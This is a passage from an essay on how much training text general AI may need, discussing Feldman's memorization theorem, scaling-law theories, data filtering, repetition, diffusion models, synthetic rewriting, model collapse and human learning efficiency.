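The third premise is the weakest of the four, because many skills, like many facts, are rarely written about. Few documents show how to tune a pipe organ, date a medieval manuscript from its handwriting or find a fault in a 1970s telephone exchange. Each of these takes judgment as well as facts, and someone who has read a description can't necessarily do it.

As with other gaps in coverage, whether AGI needs such skills in advance depends on how AGI is defined and how well the system learns after training. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, who has hardly any of these skills but could acquire most of them with a manual and some practice.

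Some rare skills might also be combinations of common ones. Someone who can read Latin, compare letter shapes and weigh evidence already has many of the skills needed to date a manuscript. But broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill that builds on simpler ones, according to the overview of earlier research in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). A developer who kept only text that directly showed the desired skills might therefore remove text the model needed to learn them.

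A system can't look up expertise that nobody has written down, but it can't learn it from rare text either, so unwritten expertise is no reason for developers to collect more rare text.

### Feldman's theorem

The best-known theoretical case for keeping rare examples is Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Feldman proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner can't get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data unless it memorizes rare examples, including many that turn out to be useless. A learner has memorized an example, in Feldman's sense, if it gets that example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong after training only on the other examples.

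A small case shows the idea. Suppose a model has to say which country a place is in, and the name gives no clue. It trains on 1,000 random questions with their answers, and will face more questions of the same kind. The questions are about three sorts of places:

- 20 famous cities, each the subject of 4% of questions (80% in total)
- 100 towns, each the subject of 0.1% of questions (10% in total)
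- 10,000 villages, each the subject of 0.001% of questions (10% in total)

The famous cities appear about 40 times each in training, so the model learns them easily. About 136 places appear exactly once, and on average 37 of them are towns and 99 are villages. A town is worth memorizing because it will come up again about once in every 1,000 questions, but memorizing a village is almost pointless because it will come up only once in 100,000. With one example of each place, the model cannot distinguish the towns from the villages. If it memorizes none of the 136, it gets an extra 3.8% of future questions wrong, nearly all of them about towns. It can avoid these errors only by memorizing the 99 villages along with the towns.

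For examples that appear once, the theorem gives this inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × M

M is the expected number of these examples that the learner gets wrong after training. τ₁ is the average frequency of an item that appeared exactly once. It is about 0.00028 in the case above, and 136 × 0.00028 gives the 3.8%. The full theorem adds similar terms for items that appeared twice, three times and so on.

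Feldman also worked out a case in which the frequencies of 50,000 items follow Zipf's law and the learner sees 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are items that appear only once. With ten equally likely answers, the best learner has an error rate of about 15%, because some items never appear in training. A learner that doesn't fit the items that appear only once has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

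The result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner doesn't know in advance which items are common.
- For many items, it can't work out the answer from the other items.
- Future questions follow the same frequencies as the training data.
- The learner answers from what it stored in training, with nothing to consult.
- A substantial share of the data consists of items that the learner expects to see about once. Without such a tail, failing to memorize costs almost nothing.

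Feldman extends the theorem to groups of similar examples, such as photographs of one bird species, where learning one example helps with the others. Mislabeled examples can also be worth memorizing if the label the learner saw is still the one most likely to be right.

There is decent evidence that something like this happens in practice. Some privacy methods prevent a model from memorizing individual examples, and Feldman cites a comparison in which such a method lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. The noise these methods add may account for part of the loss. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized images from training sets also reduced accuracy significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory directly on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular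 Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists language studies among the evidence for the theory. The survey also cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

### Is accuracy over the long tail what AGI needs?

For plain facts, the theorem weakens the argument only slightly. With an atlas, the model in the example could answer every question about the villages without having memorized any of them. Most educated adults would need an atlas too, and nobody would take that as evidence against their general intelligence.

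The theorem matters more when the rare items are situations that a system has to handle. If 80% of a tax adviser's cases are routine and the other 20% are each unusual in their own way, a system that handled only the routine cases would be a poor replacement, even though no single unusual case matters much. "Replacement AI", as Hendrycks and colleagues call it, would therefore need good accuracy across the many rare cases that come up in work.

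Even here, a good adviser can often work out an unfamiliar case from the general rules instead of relying on memory. Feldman's second assumption rules this out for the items that matter. The better a system reasons, the less often that assumption holds, and the less the system loses by not having seen rare cases. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorized to handle new cases. If so, leaving out a rare example could harm performance more than the example's own frequency suggests.

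Neither the theorem nor its extensions establish how much data is enough. The examples most worth memorizing are those that appear about once in the training set. Each tenfold increase in data brings in a new set of such examples, which are ten times rarer and each worth about a tenth as much. The theorem is better read as a reason to learn from the rare examples one already has than as a reason to collect more.

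### Why loss keeps falling as the data grows

Loss continues to fall as developers add text, even after a model has seen trillions of tokens. Whether this means that rare text teaches the model something important depends on why loss falls, and two theories explain that quite differently.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's abilities consist of separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be one fact or one skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta help with prediction far more often than others, and models learn them in roughly that order. If the frequency of the k-th most useful quantum is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), where a is a positive constant, and a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each one, two results follow:

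- The number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(1+a)), where D is the amount of data.
- The part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as D^(−a/(1+a)).

The smooth scaling curve is then an average over many small jumps. At the earlier threshold of 1,000 examples, training on 3 trillion tokens would teach a model everything that appears more than once per 3 billion tokens, and 300 trillion would extend that to once per 300 billion.

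Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of very unequal frequency. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. For real language models, they measured how loss falls with model size, which puts *a* at about 0.083. They then grouped 10,000 tokens by how a small model seemed to predict them. The theory predicts that the group sizes fall off with an exponent of 1.08, and the measured exponent was about 1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result supports the theory only weakly.

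If a is 0.083, the theory implies that a model trained on 1% of the data would learn 1.4% as many quanta, yet the removable part of its loss would be only about 40% higher. Nearly everything there is to learn would be in the rare tail, and nearly all of it would matter little for prediction. These numbers are very sensitive to the exponent. With the data exponent of 0.366 from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected scaling law, the model would learn about 5% as many quanta, and the data penalty would be 5.4 times as high.

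This fits the argument about rare text only if the skills that make up general intelligence are among the common quanta. The theory orders quanta by how often they help with prediction, so a rare skill ranks as low as an equally rare fact. Michaud and colleagues point out that one could in principle forecast when a model will gain an ability by estimating how often that ability is useful in the training text. Nobody seems to have done this for the abilities that AGI would need, although that estimate would do the most to settle the second premise.

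There are reasons to doubt the theory itself. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* describes the assumption that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta, as probably its riskiest, since performance on most tokens improves gradually. It also treats quanta as independent, though some skills clearly build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers an alternative "domino" model, which has different scaling exponents. The quanta theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but in the corrected scaling law the data exponent is slightly larger, at 0.366 against 0.348.

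*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains, without relying on a list of facts or skills, why loss falls as training data grows. In its account, more data lets a model use words further back in the text. A word is related to the words just before it and, more weakly, to those hundreds of words earlier. In a small training set, chance patterns hide the weaker relationships. A larger training set reduces this noise, so the model can learn them.

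Two measurable properties of a body of text determine how quickly this happens. The first is how fast the relationship between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which follows n^(−c). The noise in a training set of D tokens is proportional to 1/√D, so the longest usable context, where the relationship is as weak as the noise, grows as D^(1/(2c)). The second is how fast the uncertainty about the next token that extra context can remove falls as the context length n grows, which follows n^(−g). The removable part of the loss therefore falls as D^(−g/(2c)). Cagnetta and colleagues measured g at 0.325 for a collection of short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. If c were exactly 1, 100 times as much data would let a model use 10 times as much context, and the removable loss for the stories would fall by about half.

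The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the curves the researchers got by training models on both collections. It assumes that a model quickly learns the patterns within its usable context, so the length of that context limits its performance. That seems true of the models they trained, but these were small by current standards, and the theory may not describe training on trillions of tokens as well.

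If this explanation is right, a falling loss is not evidence that rare facts are useful. The short stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presumably contain few obscure facts, but loss on them still follows a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention experiments with random walks on graphs, which produce power-law scaling even though the data contain no explicit power law. If the explanation holds, a developer could leave out text about obscure subjects and still see the usual gains, provided there was enough other text to replace it.

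The theory gives weaker support for using less text overall. Following a long proof, a legal contract or a large computer program requires connecting passages that are far apart, and this is surely part of general intelligence. If models need a great deal of text to learn such connections, cutting the training set from 300 trillion tokens to 3 trillion could weaken a general skill, even if that skill is common and the developer kept every document that mattered for facts.

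## Experiments that train on less text

Developers need less text if they keep only the most useful part of it, train on the same text many times, or have a model rewrite it into a form that is easier to learn from. Researchers have measured what each approach saves, though almost always with models far smaller than those people use today.

### Keeping the most useful text

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) presents the best-known theory of pruning a training set. Ben Sorscher and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers. Error normally falls slowly as a training set grows, because most new examples resemble ones the model already handles. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that error could fall much faster if a developer ranked the examples by difficulty and kept the hard ones when data was plentiful or the easy ones when it was scarce. In practice the gain was smaller, and they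 could drop about a fifth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, without losing accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues later reported a similar pattern, in which choosing difficult examples works best with a large budget.

Text is hard to rank this way, since both subtle pages and garbage can be hard to predict. One method in *When Less is More* (2023) gives a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counts how many of the next 32 it reproduces exactly, on the theory that a model can learn more from passages it can't yet reproduce. Developers mostly filter raw web pages with simple rules and classifiers that try to recognize good writing. DCLM-Baseline, an open training set, keeps only 1% to 2% of its original Common Crawl text.

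The best filter for training data gets looser as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web pages by how closely they matched the target tasks, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. The top 3% gave the best results with little compute, but looser filters overtook it as compute increased. The models saw each token only once, so a shortage of filtered text can't explain this. Larger models seem to benefit from noisy, varied pages that hinder small ones.

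In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering helps at all once compute is no longer a limit. They took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter required only a couple of common English words such as "the" and kept 50% of the text. The strictest, the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, with as many passes over the text as their compute allowed.

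The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did poorly on unfiltered text and looked unlikely to catch up with most of the versions trained on filtered text, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions. The researchers measured loss on cleaner text, including educational pages, so the gain did not come only from predicting junk better.

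Mohri and colleagues found that even web pages with their words in random order can improve a model. They mixed ordinary text with up to eight times as much scrambled text. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with every mixture except the largest than with ordinary text alone. A scrambled page about France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without also learning the scrambled word order.

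This result is evidence against the view that most of the web is worthless, but it doesn't show that AGI needs the discarded part. The strictest filter left 14 million tokens, so the experiment compared a small amount of good text with a much larger amount of mixed text. A developer who filters the whole web still has trillions of good tokens.

Filtering also remains the better choice with the amounts of compute used today. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after one pass over the 670-million-token pool, about three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten over a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this to a full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would become the better choice at around 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. With four passes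 over the text, that much compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

### What selection does to rare facts

Average loss is a poor guide to which facts a model remembers, and a model can hold only a limited number. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a blog summary of experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, puts the limit at about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if each appears 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found a similar limit with ordinary text. Once a model reaches the limit, enlarging the training set doesn't increase the total it memorizes, so it retains less of each document and relies more on general patterns.

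Storing some facts therefore leaves less room for others. In one of Allen-Zhu's experiments, an eighth of the training tokens held useful facts about people, and the rest described a huge number of other people, each mentioned very rarely. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the other text cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. When each appeared 1,000 times, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. When the other text instead repeated the same few facts, it did little harm.

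A developer can exploit this by leaving some facts out. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) used the training loss to choose which text to keep, aiming to leave fewer facts, with more even frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters trained on the selected part of Wikipedia memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as one trained in the usual way. It matched a model ten times larger trained on all of Wikipedia.

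This is compatible with Feldman's theorem that not memorizing rare examples can increase a model's error. A small model can't store them all, and pruning lets the developer choose which ones to leave out. The gain from pruning should shrink as models grow and can store more, but a model of any size will lack the facts in the discarded text unless it can look them up.

### Models that have read only old text

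Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain year, which helps to show what recent writing adds. The largest such model described so far is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of compute on recent web pages.

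The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numerical tasks. The old-text model did clearly worse on knowledge tests and on average across standard tests. Some of the test questions would have made no sense to anyone in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the many mistakes software made when transcribing the old pages from scanned images. In a separate experiment with the same old texts, models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The earlier comparison therefore probably understates how much a model could learn from what people had written by 1930.

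Programming was much harder for talkie. Levine and colleagues gave models a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. Models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than those trained on the web, and their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with model size. These results are modest evidence that a general skill can transfer to a field missing from the training text, and stronger evidence that including text about the field makes an enormous difference.

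A second model, TypewriterLM, has an even earlier cut-off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library, making about 2.6 passes over the text. The table compares it with other models on two multiple-choice tests where guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and HellaSwag has questions about how an everyday scene is most likely to continue.

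| Model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

GPT-2 XL beat TypewriterLM on both tests with less than a quarter as many parameters. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their training text's date, and the tests are about the modern world. Old documents are also difficult to date, so talkie's training data included some text from after its intended cutoff, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

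*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It cites earlier findings that models do worse on text written after their training data ends and that making them larger doesn't fix this. Recent text evidently contains things a model can't work out from older text. Still, Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and that this should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

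### Repeating the same text

The standard study of repetition is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, and that further passes helped less and less. They expressed this as an effective number of tokens:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

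U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and its estimated value is about 15. With that value, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. This multiple can't exceed 16, however many passes are made.

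Too many passes over the same text make a model worse, because it eventually starts to memorize that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. This is called overfitting, and larger models are more prone to it. This formula doesn't account for overfitting, so under it extra passes can become useless but never harmful.

Kim and colleagues looked for ways to avoid overfitting when training on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They began with the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. The best loss they reached with this approach was about 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

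Their first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero, so the model is less able to memorize chance details of the training text. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models here was 3.2. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, and the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. The standard approach would need 2.29 times as much text to match that.

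Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the text. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. This may be because the text contains many useful patterns and each model happens to learn a different selection. Letting each model overfit slightly more than would be ideal for a model used alone also improved the results.

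Combining larger models with larger ensembles would lower the loss to an estimated 3.17 in the limit of infinitely many infinitely large models. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text with the standard approach. Each model made roughly 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, and training the ensemble took about 10,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same text.

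Users don't have to run the whole ensemble. The researchers had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model's loss was 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32 and much better than the 3.57 of the best single model trained in the ordinary way.

They also tried a more practical case, giving an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and then combined averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. This is the largest saving of text in the study, but it applies only to learning a specialty, because Llama had already been trained on trillions of tokens of other text.

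### How model size changes the cost of repetition

Two papers from 2026 replace Muennighoff's formula with laws that account better for overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes. They kept the usual scaling law, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form, the law is:

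L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the familiar ones, with U(1 + R) as the total number of training tokens. The last term is the penalty, where P is a constant fitted to the experiments. Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of distinct text doubles the penalty. A more detailed version replaces the last term with P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, where δ, γ and κ are also fitted. The fitted δ is above 1, so each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

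To test the detailed version, Lovelace and colleagues used each of three laws to choose a model for the same budget of 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, then trained all three. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Law used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
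|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

A developer who is short of text but not compute should therefore stop repeating the text at some point and use the remaining compute on a larger model. Strong weight decay moves that point, since it reduced the constant P by about 70%. This fits well with Kim and colleagues' results.

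Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found another problem with the usual law. It adds a penalty for limited model size to a penalty for limited data, which implies that having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million raises every model's loss by the same amount. In their experiments, the increase was greater for larger models. Their law, SoftQ, links the two penalties so that a shortage of either resource limits the benefit of the other. It fitted their results much better, and also those of Kim and colleagues. If SoftQ holds for much larger runs, the usual law underestimates how much a shortage of text hurts the biggest models.

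### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns by filling in blanks instead of always predicting the next token. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from very few to nearly all, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a new exercise every time.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million tokens. After one pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion models did much worse, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. But the ordinary models were at their best after about 50 passes and then got worse, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes and ended with a slightly lower loss, 3.55 against 3.71.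 For diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about 100 passes, compared with four for ordinary models.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that a diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens roughly matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a billion-parameter diffusion model for 480 passes over 1 billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag but only 33% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions where guessing gives 25%. Heavy repetition taught the model a good deal about how ordinary situations unfold, but couldn't supply academic knowledge that was missing from the training text.

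Later work suggests that much of diffusion's advantage came from comparing it with badly tuned ordinary models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the gain mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with similar noise and weight decay. When Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, diffusion had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay improved both, to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two were about equal.

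Hiding tokens still helped a little on top of strong weight decay. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both the normal text and a version with random tokens hidden, the models improved as much as they would have with about 1.3 times as much text.

Diffusion also becomes less attractive as the amount of text grows. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute at which it overtakes the ordinary method rises with the 2.17 power of the number of distinct tokens. Their formula gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 5 × 10^32 for 100 trillion, which is a million times the compute of the largest known run. An extrapolation that long can't be exact, but diffusion looks more useful for small specialist collections than for the whole web.

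### Rewriting text so that it teaches more

A model learns a fact far better from different wordings than from identical copies. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and then on questions about half of the people. With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about the other half. With several versions in different words and sentence orders, they answered 96% correctly. Adding a group of people with five biographies each also raised accuracy on people with only one, from 4.4% to 86.8%, apparently because the model had learned to store facts in a form it could retrieve.

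This may explain two findings that *FictionalQA* (2025) cites from earlier research. Removing duplicate documents often improves a model, yet models also learn more about subjects that come up often in their training text. An extra copy of a page adds little, but a second account of the same events can make the facts usable.

Developers can produce such variations cheaply by having a model rewrite existing pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model restate noisy web pages in styles such as encyclopedia prose or questions and answers, which sped up pretraining about threefold. Models can also write new training material. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of carefully selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written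 by GPT-3.5. It solved about half the problems in a standard Python test on the first attempt, an excellent result for its size at the time.

GPT-3.5, however, was itself trained on a large part of the web. It could write a clear textbook on Python because it had already learned Python from a huge amount of code and discussion. The figure of 7 billion tokens covers only phi-1's own training, so it greatly understates how much text the whole process used.

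Saponati (2026), in *building a cognitive core 1*, trained models with 0.8 billion parameters on a collection of mathematical texts, either in their original form or rewritten by a model of the same size. One kind of rewriting spelled out the reasoning, another turned documents into study notes, and a third made them easier to learn from. Models trained with rewritten text reached the final score of those trained on the originals with 3 to 6 times fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and about 2.5 times fewer on the harder MATH500. The improvement can't come from a larger teacher, since the writer was the same size. But the writer was one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had already been pretrained, and Saponati leaves open how much of the gain comes from knowledge passed on from that pretraining.

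Two other experiments avoid the objection more completely. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used a computer program to generate school mathematics problems, and trained models with about 100 million parameters only on these. After training on problems of up to 21 steps, the models still solved over 80% of problems with 32 steps. They did even better after training on solutions that included mistakes followed by corrections. A model can evidently learn real reasoning without training on web text or on the output of a model that was, though here the reasoning was confined to one narrow type of problem.

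In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the original and generated text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, against 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way. The first model was trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so generated text can help even when it adds no outside knowledge. The researchers suggest that the method works like a small ensemble, because the new model combines what the first one learned with what it learns on its own.

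### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the cycle. Unusual material disappeared first, and after several generations the models produced nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

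Chance alone can remove rare facts. Suppose each model mentions facts at the same rate as they appeared in its training set, and a fact appears once in the first training set. There is a 37% chance that the next training set omits it, and then no later model can recover it. After five generations, the chance that it has been lost is 73%. A fact that started with 100 appearances will almost certainly still be there. Repeated training on model output therefore removes rare facts while leaving common knowledge mostly intact, at least at first.

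The main reply is that developers can keep the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared what happens when each generation's new text replaces the old data and when it is added to the old data. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows with every generation if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting value if they accumulate. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping 10% of the original data made the damage much smaller, and Kim and colleagues avoided collapse by mixing the original text with the generated text.

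Model collapse is thus a poor reason to think that synthetic data can't help, though it does support preserving human text and continuing to collect it. Old human text doesn't cover new events, so model collapse could return for recent knowledge if most new web pages are machine-written and developers can't tell which ones.

### How much text the methods save

The table gives the savings from repetition and rewriting. A saving of 3 times means a model needs a third as much text to reach the same result. The table leaves out filtering, because its main benefit is a better model for the same compute, and pruning facts, because that saves parameters rather than text.

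| Method | Saving | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes instead of one | 3.7 times | Muennighoff and colleagues' fitted formula |
| Strong weight decay with a larger model | 2.1 times, or 2.3 at the estimated limit | 200 million tokens |
| The same with ensembles | 3.75 times, or 5.2 at the estimated limit | 200 million tokens |
| Ensembles for extra training in mathematics | 17.5 times | 4 billion tokens, with an existing Llama model |
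| Random gaps in the text | 1.3 times | 200 to 400 million tokens |
| Diffusion | Over 3 times, but little against a well-tuned ordinary model | 500 million tokens |
| Rewritten mathematical text | 3 to 6 times on easier problems, 2.5 on harder ones | Models with 0.8 billion parameters |

Multiplying these numbers together would exaggerate the total savings. Weight decay, random gaps and diffusion all reduce overfitting, so a developer who uses one has less to gain from the others. The savings from weight decay and ensembles are in addition to the gains from ordinary repetition, because the baseline already trained on the text many times.

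None of these experiments comes close to frontier scale. Most of the savings in the table come from experiments with no more than 4 billion distinct tokens, while the largest disclosed training sets have over 30 trillion. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will stay about the same with more text, but they base this on training sets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. If they are right, a 5.2-fold saving would give developers about 2.4 more years before they run out of text, assuming data use doubles every year.

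Compute is the more immediate obstacle. A compute-optimal run on 30 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and using 10,000 times as much, as the best ensemble did, would take 3 × 10^30. Developers can still get part of the benefit with much less compute. Stronger weight decay adds almost none, and a few passes over the data or a small ensemble may be feasible. Cutting data needs by a factor of two or three at frontier scale seems plausible, but the full fivefold reduction looks out of reach for years.

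The savings are also likely to be smaller for rare facts than for general skills. Most of these comparisons match models on average loss or on a few tests of reasoning and common sense. A more efficient model might reach the same average loss with a fifth of the text, but it would not have been trained on the facts that appear only in the other four-fifths.

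## Why people learn from far less text

People learn from less than a hundred-thousandth of the text in the largest disclosed training sets, and nobody has fully explained how. Combining very large models with ensembles might cut a language model's need for text only about fivefold.

### The size of the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour and estimates the total by adulthood at roughly 200 million tokens. At that rate, fourteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives 184 million words, or about 245 million tokens, which is close to his estimate.

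Estimates for young children are similar. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts a child's input during early development at 10 to 100 million words. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calculates 105 million words by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, but treats this as far too high. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

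| Learner | Tokens | Multiple of an 18-year-old's input |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 67 million | 0.3 |
| Adult of 18 | 200 million | 1 |
| Adult of 50 | 560 million | 2.8 |
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 1,500 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 7,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 165,000 |

Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which would be right only for a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. The gap extends beyond language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience.

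Language models use some of the extra text to learn things that people never learn. The essayist Gwern Branwen (2024) points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model of 2024 knew about far more subjects than any individual. Small models such as GPT-2 also seem to predict text better than people can, though they are much less capable in other ways. A person with 200 million tokens and a model with 33 trillion have therefore learned different things, and the ratio between the two numbers overstates, by an unknown amount, how much worse the model is at learning.

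### What the human example proves

People can develop general intelligence with about 200 million tokens of language, far less than one percent of the world's text, but they also have a human brain and a human upbringing.

One adult can do only a few jobs, so the example is weaker evidence about a system that has to replace the whole workforce. But such a system might still need relatively little text. If it needed everything that 1,000 different specialists had heard and read, with no overlap between them, the total would be 200 billion tokens, or 0.6% of DeepSeek's training set.

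None of this shows that present training methods could produce a general system from so little text, and how the brain does so is largely unknown. Some forecasts still use the computation in a human lifetime as an anchor for how much training AGI will take.

*AI Learning Efficiency* is more pessimistic, arguing that a system this bad at learning probably doesn't deserve to be called generally intelligent and that AGI will need breakthroughs beyond larger language models. That seems too strong, because a system could learn wastefully in training and still be able to do nearly everything afterward. Patel, who thinks better data explains most recent progress, notes that a developer can train a model on far more material than anyone could read in a lifetime and then spread the cost over billions of uses. Wasteful learning is a more serious problem where there isn't that much material, as with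 a rare trade or a company's own procedures.

### Evolution as earlier training

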